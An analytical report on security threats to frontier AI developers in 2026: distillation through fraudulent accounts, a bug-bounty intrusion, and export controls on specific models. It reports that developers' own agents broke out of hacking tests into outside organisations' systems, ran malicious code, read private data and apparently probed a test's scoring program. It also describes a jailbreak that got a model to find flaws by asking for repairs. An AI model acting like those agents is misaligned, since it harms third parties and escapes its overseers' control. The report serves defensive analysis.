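Some evidence suggests a closer connection. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and official and company documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers affiliated with the Chinese military and defence industry have done much of the published work on distilling without being detected. Evidence that Beijing encourages distillation does not show that it told Alibaba to open thousands of false accounts.

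Other evidence suggests that the companies were acting for themselves. ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, has banned its AI division from distilling anyone else's models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. That would be odd if the state had ordered the industry to copy. Moonshot also sent Claude surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, and DeepSeek sent it work for a Chinese police system. A government directing these campaigns is unlikely to have wanted such records sent to an American company.

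Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers distill for commercial reasons, because they are short of good training data, while developers inside big technology groups can draw on data from the groups' other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, one of the biggest of these groups, of distillation, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason. On the published evidence, these are commercial campaigns that the Chinese government probably knows about and has not stopped.

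Whether copying through accounts is an attack depends on how it is done. The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal, and training on answers against the seller's terms of use is first of all a breach of contract. Anthropic wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, which suggests that it doesn't think current law is clear enough. But the resellers also use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use an account at its owner's expense. This is fraud whatever the answers are used for, and "attack" describes it much better than it describes paying for a subscription under a false name.

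On 9 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The longer statement in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, from the state-run newspaper Global Times, adds that the security agencies were serving private commercial interests and that some American developers impose unfair geographic restrictions on their customers.

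The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, correctly noting that American companies distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines could legally learn from it. The ministry's point is a good answer to objections to distillation itself, but it does not excuse the use of false identities and stolen cards.

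Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where copying amounted to intellectual-property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

### How much the copying has contributed

Hindustan Times reports that researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks it could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow the American ones.

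ChinaTalk's extra seven months include the gains from distillation and from other advantages of following. Followers can adopt methods that American developers have already proven, buy similar training data more cheaply, read published work and perhaps receive stolen secrets. Distillation alone should therefore account for less than seven months. Both estimates are informed judgements, because nobody can test how Chinese AI would have developed over the past two years without American models.

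The effect also varies between companies and over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but that the use by Moonshot and MiniMax was much broader. Anthropic later counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many, so the February judgement may not hold for DeepSeek's later models.

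Researchers have also looked for traces of copying in the models themselves. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* measures how closely a model's answers resemble another's and whether it misidentifies itself. Most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. But resemblance is weak evidence of secret copying, because the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on it can come to resemble ChatGPT.

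A better test may be under way. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's newest defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company says the effect may not last. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. If the reduction is real and other American developers do the same, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following months, unless distillation matters less than its critics believe.

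Even on the high estimates, copying has a limit. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told his staff that distilling Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. A state that stole the weights would match the developer immediately, at least until the next release. Repeated copying may well do more damage to a developer's commercial lead over several years, but stolen weights matter more if the concern is one dangerous model in the wrong hands, especially a model that is not on general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models.

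### Checks on customers and their cost

Someone who thinks copying through accounts is the larger loss would spend first on identifying customers, then on monitoring how they use the model and sharing the results with other developers. Most of this is cheaper and quicker than the buildings and hardware SL5 requires, but some of the burden falls on honest customers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies face a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to access.

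Identity checks most burden people with good reasons to look unusual. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, so a student or a two-person company now has more to prove. Anyone who fails a check triggered by Anthropic's systems loses the account.

Monitoring also produces false alarms, because honest users vastly outnumber distillers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of the distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 4,950 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers, so about 95 per cent of the flagged accounts are innocent. Asking all the flagged customers for identification would be a nuisance. Secretly giving them worse answers, as the agencies recommend for suspected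 distillers, would be much more harmful, because an engineer or a doctor could not tell that the model had become less reliable. The agencies advised telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but this would not help ordinary customers. Developers should secretly alter answers only in confirmed cases.

Measures against distillation also affect customers who are not distilling. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful to a distiller but also harder for a customer to check. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it detects distillation, so a customer may pay for a request that was wrongly refused. The new measures might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

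Doing nothing would hurt honest users too. Strangers use the accounts of people whose API keys were stolen, and resellers often save their customers' conversations and sell them to developers as training data. Names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who used Xiaomi's models ended up in requests to Claude.

Sharing intelligence is the hardest of the three measures to do without, because a distiller thwarted by one model's safeguards can move to another model. Z.AI gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American developer, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A shared list of suspicious addresses, payment details and usage patterns would help the other developer recognise such users. It would also spread mistakes.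 A customer whom one developer wrongly flagged could lose access to every developer's models, so customers would need a way to appeal.

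## The view that ordinary weaknesses and the developers' own agents come first

In the autumn of 2026, the start-up Cathedral read some of Anthropic's internal messages. Its AI agents (models that use software tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one) got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Neither closer checks on customers nor a hardware limit on outgoing data would have stopped this. People who want developers to start by fixing ordinary weaknesses expect a state to choose the same kind of route, because it takes few resources. They also point out that developers' own agents carried out the best-documented break-ins of 2026 involving frontier models.

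### Why a state would take the easy way in

An intelligence agency risks exposing a zero-day each time it uses one, and the zero-day loses its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and repairs it. The agency therefore has good reason to try stolen passwords and known flaws in unpatched programs first, and to save its zero-days for targets it can't breach any other way.

The Chinese group GTG-1002 relied on passwords when it attacked about 30 organisations in 2025. It had Claude collect user names and passwords from the targets' databases, then used the valid ones to steal private data, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, but a group that tries 30 targets at once can fail many times and still steal data.

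In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of real attacks involving AI with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They found patterns that challenge the usual practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their sophistication or the range of their techniques.

A developer is also exposed to weaknesses in everything it buys or connects to. The Deep View (2026), a technology newsletter, suggests that the weakest points may be open-source packages, connections between AI agents and other software, programmers' logins, and automated pipelines that build and release code with little human involvement. The unauthorised group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 came in through a supplier. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the supplier's environment, according to News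 Anarchist (2026), an anonymous website.

Connections between AI models and other software are a growing part of this problem. The firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. In one experiment, its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had released patches for the five flaws the firm disclosed publicly, but many of those it reported privately were still open in late November, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). The researchers did not report breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

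The number of outside programs a developer uses matters as much as the quality of each one. Suppose a developer uses 100, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and uses before anyone repairs it. If the chances are independent, the probability that an attacker gets into at least one program is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Using only 20 programs would lower that to about 18 per cent, and so would cutting the risk from each of the 100 to 0.2 per cent. The developer can reduce the number of programs by itself, but it needs its suppliers to make each one safer.

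Anthropic can repair its own systems but has to wait for other people to repair theirs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company announced the internal repairs in November 2026. Anthropic had also found 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, but could confirm repairs for only 629, about 12 per cent. The internal total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each issue was, since one unguarded route to the model weights would matter more than thousands of outdated settings.

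### The Cathedral test

Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk once led, founded Cathedral in 2026. The start-up tested Anthropic under the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral sent Anthropic its findings in early October, and the Washington Post reported them on 26 October.

The test took longer than the "12 hours" in the headlines. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to third-party software, according to Anthropic's statement in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* attributes the failed attempts to human researchers and the later success to AI agents, which took less than 12 hours.

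If TechRadar is right, the test does not show that the agents were better hackers than the people, because the people had attacked the harder target. In *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart*, the Romanian site Playtech also notes that the published details are too sparse to show how much the agents did without human help.

The business magazine Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of what Cathedral reached. The agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. The systems they entered also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, program code or customers' conversations with Claude.

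A state that wanted to run Claude would have gained nothing directly from this, though it might have picked up some training methods from the chat messages. A foreign intelligence service could also use the salaries and job offers to choose which employees to try to bribe.

Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the incident's consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. The published accounts do not show whether Cathedral broke the rules.

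Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It said it disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that the company also informed federal officials. The response was quick, but the monitoring may have missed the rest of the activity, and it is unclear from the statement how long Cathedral had access before the first alert. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security told TechRadar that someone independent should verify that the routes are closed.

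Cathedral had a lot to gain from a dramatic result. It works on offensive and defensive cyber operations for the US military and government, and three federal agencies recently gave it contracts. Investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic had a reason to play down the result, because it had filed to sell shares to the public hours before the story broke.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI start-up Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems was an acute problem for the whole industry. He also thought the report revealed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers, and that the company could have done better. Several other security researchers saw a basic failure in bought software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, according to Independent en Español's *Startup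 de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*. Their judgement supports the view that ordinary weaknesses come first, because a developer with some of the best hacking models had still left a common kind of gap open.

### Whether China could do the same

A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. The official also compared the importance of Anthropic's technology to that of nuclear weapons.

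Cathedral is a start-up that has raised $160 million, and one of its founders was the Pentagon's chief data officer. But it still has far fewer people than China's intelligence services, so if Cathedral could find these flaws, a Chinese agency probably could too.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give software makers 30 days to repair serious flaws before it publishes them, down from 90. One reason was that a flaw found by one AI model is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

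Cathedral did have one advantage over a spy because it had permission to try. It could probe Anthropic's software for days with little fear of prosecution, and it had little to lose if it was noticed. A Chinese team that set off the same alarm could lose its access and reveal tools it was using against other targets. Such a team would have to work more slowly, so 12 hours is a poor estimate of how long a secret operation would take.

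The reasoning also does not extend to the model weights. Cathedral reached sales, personnel and IT systems, and a developer can keep its weights on a separate network from all of these. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but this is only weak evidence that they were safe, because Cathedral says it deliberately limited its access, which a state would not do. The official's inference is reasonable as a claim about what China could do to Anthropic's business systems. The test provides no evidence that China has broken into those systems or could have copied a model.

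### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

An early report, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026), mentioned two agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 had joined the attack. They came from a group of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring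 program worked. Common Dreams counted two outside companies among the victims of OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it did not name, with the earliest incident in April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They had reached the internet from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic, and then entered the victims' production infrastructure, the systems they use for their real work.

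The models are known to have done more than gain unauthorised entry. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. According to Anthropic's share-sale filing, four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. In one case, NDTV reported, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's private information.

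In the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July, the models did not use any previously unknown software flaw. This is the best evidence for treating ordinary weaknesses and developers' own agents as a single priority. Even Mythos 5, which is among the strongest hacking models that any developer has built, got into a real organisation this way. Better routine security at the victims might have stopped it.

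The detailed documentation of agent incidents is a weaker reason to put agents first. Outsiders know so much about these incidents because the developers owned the agents and had records of what they did, whereas states do not publish their logs. State intrusions could be more common and more harmful than agent incidents and still leave less public evidence. The agent cases do show that such accidents happen at two leading developers and harm organisations that never agreed to take part in a test.

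### Defences that work against both

A spy with a stolen password and an AI agent that goes beyond its task create much the same problem for a defender, because in both cases an authorised account does something its owner never intended. Several defences work even if nobody knows which of the two is responsible.

| Measure | Use against an intruder | Use against a misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
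| Separate networks | Keep someone who enters the personnel system away from the weights | Keep an agent under test away from the internet and from the developer's other systems |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what a stolen account can open | Limit the agent to the files and tools its task requires |
| Protected logs | Help investigators find out what the intruder read | Help investigators find out what the agent did |
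| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the theft of weights | Slow down an agent that copies weights out, but do little to stop it attacking others |
| Vetting of staff | Helps against planted or easily bribed employees | Has no direct effect |
| Secure buildings | Help against burglars, tampering and listening devices | Have no direct effect |
| Training the model to stay within its task | Has no direct effect | Makes a break-in less likely |

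Narrow permissions are the most obvious answer to the Cathedral case. A program that manages job offers does not need to read engineers' conversations, and if its permissions don't allow it to, an attacker who takes it over can't read them either. Similarly, an agent that repairs one program needs that program's code and perhaps a way to test it, but not a password that opens everything its human supervisor can open. Narrow permissions cause delays, because people and agents have to ask for more access whenever their work changes.

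Limits on outgoing data are much better at protecting weights than at preventing incidents like those of 2026. A million chat messages of 500 bytes each total 500 megabytes, which would take a little over an hour to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. If a supplier stores the messages on its own servers, they never pass through the developer's connection at all. An agent attacking another company also sends very little data, and ten thousand commands of 1 kilobyte each would take 80 seconds. To stop such an agent, a developer has to restrict which outside addresses it can reach as well as how much data it can send.

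Logs are useful only if someone reads them in time, and they must be stored where neither an intruder nor an agent can alter them. They can also contain secrets worth stealing. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem for business customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customer data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This would leave less for a thief to take, but also less for investigators to examine after an incident.

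Vetting and secure buildings guard against people, so they don't directly stop an agent that is already running on the developer's machines. They are still needed against a state that sends a false applicant or hides a microphone, as a Saudi national allegedly did in an OpenAI conference room. A developer that is unsure whether spies or agents are the greater danger should therefore start with the first three measures in the table, which help against both.

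### A state that hides and comes back

People who put states first reply that a developer can find and stop a misbehaving agent, because the developer owns the computers, can examine the agent's commands and can switch it off. A state hides its activity and looks for another route when a defender closes one. It may also spend years preparing its next attack, which an agent that breaks into a company during a test does not do.

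The incidents of 2026 support only part of this reply. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, when the victim had already made the attack public. Anthropic took roughly three months to disclose its earliest case, which it found only because another company's accident prompted a review. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic also warns that agents could act "before effective intervention is possible". However, both developers could eventually identify the models responsible, with more certainty than investigators usually have when they attribute an attack to a state.

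The reply is more convincing about what happens after a developer has fixed the common faults. A criminal gang that finds no easy way in may choose another victim, but a state that wants one company's weights will use a zero-day or recruit an employee. Routine security makes these attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. A developer that only fixed weaknesses in its permissions and suppliers would still be exposed to the attackers who could do the most lasting damage.

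That is an argument for doing both, which is easier because they take different amounts of time. A developer can remove an unnecessary supplier or narrow an agent's permissions within weeks, while a secure data centre takes years to plan and build. But the two jobs compete for experienced security engineers. Cathedral needed only bought programs, and an engineer who spends a year designing an isolated facility can't spend that year checking what a hundred such programs can read.

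## The view that the threat is overstated

Sceptics accept that states break into technology companies and that AI models can write attack code, but they doubt that the newest models have changed the threat as much as the warnings imply. They also point out that some of those giving the warnings may have a financial interest, such as Cathedral, which had federal contracts for cyber work when its break-in at Anthropic made the news. Sceptics also complain that outsiders can't check the most alarming claims, and that the resulting restrictions take useful tools away from defenders.

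### Who gains from a warning

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and the documents that come with them as advertising aimed at customers and investors, though it accepts that some of the claims are true. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone also suggests to a bank that it may be the best one to buy. The post uses Mythos as one example and criticises the podcast host Rob Wiblin for repeating what Anthropic said about the model with almost no analysis of his own.

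*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the open letter that OpenAI published in August 2026, has the same weakness. OpenAI sells cyber tools, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which also signed, sell security products to the organisations that the letter urges to act.

Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt rivals. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, but complying with the same rules can take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. China's Commerce Ministry made a related complaint, saying that the American agencies' advisory on distillation served private commercial interests.

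Cathedral had a strong motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to check its findings but doesn't make them false. The security executive Alex Stamos took them seriously, and he is hard to dismiss as an alarmist because he had led the opposition to the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

Alarm can also hurt a company's business. Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do probably helped to persuade the US government that a flaw in a related model was an emergency. The government's order took both models offline while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors then had to consider that Washington could switch off the company's main product overnight. The original warnings could still have been advertising whose effects the company misjudged. Anthropic's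 announcement in July that its models had broken into three organisations is better evidence of candour, because it embarrassed the company from the start.

Some of the evidence for the threat comes from bodies that have no product to sell. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute used. The institute needs developers to give it access, but they don't fund it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. Sceptics are right to discount a company's claims about its own product when nobody else has tested it, but they have much less reason to discount the institute's results.

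### "Almost all of our classified systems"

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

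Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. According to FedScoop, he had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a week earlier that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. He therefore had a reason to choose striking words, although his position also gives him access to briefings that his critics don't get.

The confirmed facts are more modest. On 23 June an anonymous American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic lets vetted organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

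After finding a flaw, an attacker must still reach the faulty program, write code that exploits the flaw, and get past any other defences. Many flaws let an attacker crash a program but not steal files.

"Almost all" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many systems were tested. If the testers chose ten systems and the model got into nine, Rudd could fairly have said "almost all" about the test, but Warner's words would suggest that the model could get into nine-tenths of the country's classified systems. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* limited the claim to the systems tested. That is a sensible reading, but Warner's statement didn't include that limit.

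After The Economist quoted Warner, social media users turned the quotation into news that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although no outsider had broken in. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, posted a clarification on 21 June. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that he regretted quoting Warner without caveats. Joshi thought the words should not be taken literally, and that the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. This was his own interpretation, and the NSA has not published one.

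Two security specialists raised further doubts in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria said that, judging by the months since its release, Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant problems.

Both points are more reassuring about amateurs than about states. An intelligence agency employs experts, and it may already have an agent or a tampered device inside the network. Sanabria's view also conflicts with Anthropic's report that engineers without security training found flaws by asking the model to look for them. Anthropic has an interest in people believing that report, and an outside trial with untrained users would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

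Outsiders can conclude at most that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some classified systems. Sceptics have similar doubts about Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because a government can't publish the flaws in its own networks.

A company has less excuse for withholding its report on a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. Before then, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code calculated from the text. When it later released the report, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed. This would stop the company from inventing discoveries afterwards, though it wouldn't show that the flaws were serious.

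### Whether Mythos was a leap

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, doubted the alarm about Mythos from early on. In a post of 9 April 2026, he gave three reasons to think the announcement was overblown, according to *Gary Marcus*, AI Fans' guide to his writing. But two days later he described Claude Code as the biggest advance since the large language model.

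In May Marcus argued in a post that the panic over AI progress was misplaced. According to the summary in ClawdBytes (2026), his main evidence was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. Mythos scored about what one would expect from earlier models. Marcus also thought that much of the improvement came from symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, rather than from making the model larger.

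This is a good answer to the claim that Mythos came out of nowhere, but a model can be on trend and still be the first to do something dangerous. The index also measures general ability, and hacking skill might improve faster or slower. It makes no difference to a victim whether the attacker's skill came from the model or from its tools, but it could matter to a thief, who might copy the weights and still lack the tools.

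Marcus also criticised METR's best-known measure, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. He considers 50 per cent too low a bar. It plainly is for an accountant or a surgeon, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 per cent. But if the attack has five steps in a row and the model gets only one try at each, it succeeds 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3 per cent.

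Real attacks fall between these figures. Attempts are rarely independent, since a model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again, and every failure may set off an alarm. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest for attacks on well-monitored networks and weakest when an attacker can try thousands of neglected ones.

He also expects exponential growth to level off eventually, but the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in the AI Security Institute's later test shows no sign of this yet.

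### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

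The order did not specify the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable refused to review faulty code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a China-linked group would use the method to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

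On 14 June Stamos, then at the security start-up Corridor, published an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. It had over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) two days later. The signatories called the disputed capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same work.

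Anthropic later tested this and reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the signatories had reached a similar view from their own work with competing models. The government, which had the opposite interest, has not published a test that contradicts Anthropic's result.

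Many of the signatories had interests too, since they worked for companies that sell security products or depend on AI models to check code. Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models, so it could both lose and gain from the suspension. Politics may also have played a part. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration disliked Anthropic's choice of Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, because officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Because those involved had so many different motives, only the technical comparison is of much use.

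The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other senators were still asking which standards the administration had applied, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office. Warner wants compulsory testing, so people who take the threat seriously can also criticise the suspension.

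The Stamos letter only weakly supports the idea that AI adds little to hacking. It says that AI has been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". Its signatories thought the danger was already widespread and that removing one product would not reduce it. The letter also says that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Stamos was more careful in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), where he said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. This evidence still supports the narrower claim that Fable, with its safeguards on, gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

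### What defenders lose

The suspension cut off people whose job is to test or use such models for defence. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos, Straight Arrow reports, and so did parts of the NSA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The order therefore made Anthropic's claims about the model harder to check for two weeks or more.

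Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Moussouris had argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the jailbreak, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, as Moussouris had predicted. When the classifier blocks a programmer's request, an older model answers instead.

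Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. He says defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or something nearly as good. That is a prudent assumption for someone protecting a power station, but it is not evidence that adversaries have such models. An attacker who depends on a commercial model loses access to it when everyone else does.

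Advocates of open-weight models go further, arguing that defenders who run a model on their own computers don't lose it when a government issues an order, and can remove refusals that get in the way of their work. The senators' letter cites a case from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company and the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. Models may refuse such work because examining an attacker's code can look very much like writing it. Stamos also said that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable at analysing security flaws.

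Publishing a model's weights gives attackers the same freedom as defenders, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. Advocates of open weights reply that attackers already have these models. That is true of every model whose weights are public, and it makes restrictions on ordinary code review look pointless. But it doesn't follow that a developer should publish a model as capable as Mythos, which attackers could not simply download.

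A developer could remove some of its models' refusals for incident responders it has vetted. It would have to vet them before an attack, because a company can't wait for vetting while its network is under attack.

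## What state groups have taken from large technology platforms

State hackers have stolen source code, officials' email, customers' passwords and a cryptographic key that could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's email service. Public records are fairly detailed about such losses, but they show only the minimum number of successful break-ins. People still disagree about how often states break into technology companies and how much they take.

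### The attack on Google

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate network, which it disclosed four weeks later in *A new approach to China* (2010). The hackers stole intellectual property that Google did not describe. They also tried to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists but reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

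Google also discovered that outsiders were routinely getting into the accounts of dozens of people who supported human rights in China. They did this without breaking into Google, probably by tricking the users or infecting their computers, and they got far more email than the people who had attacked the company itself.

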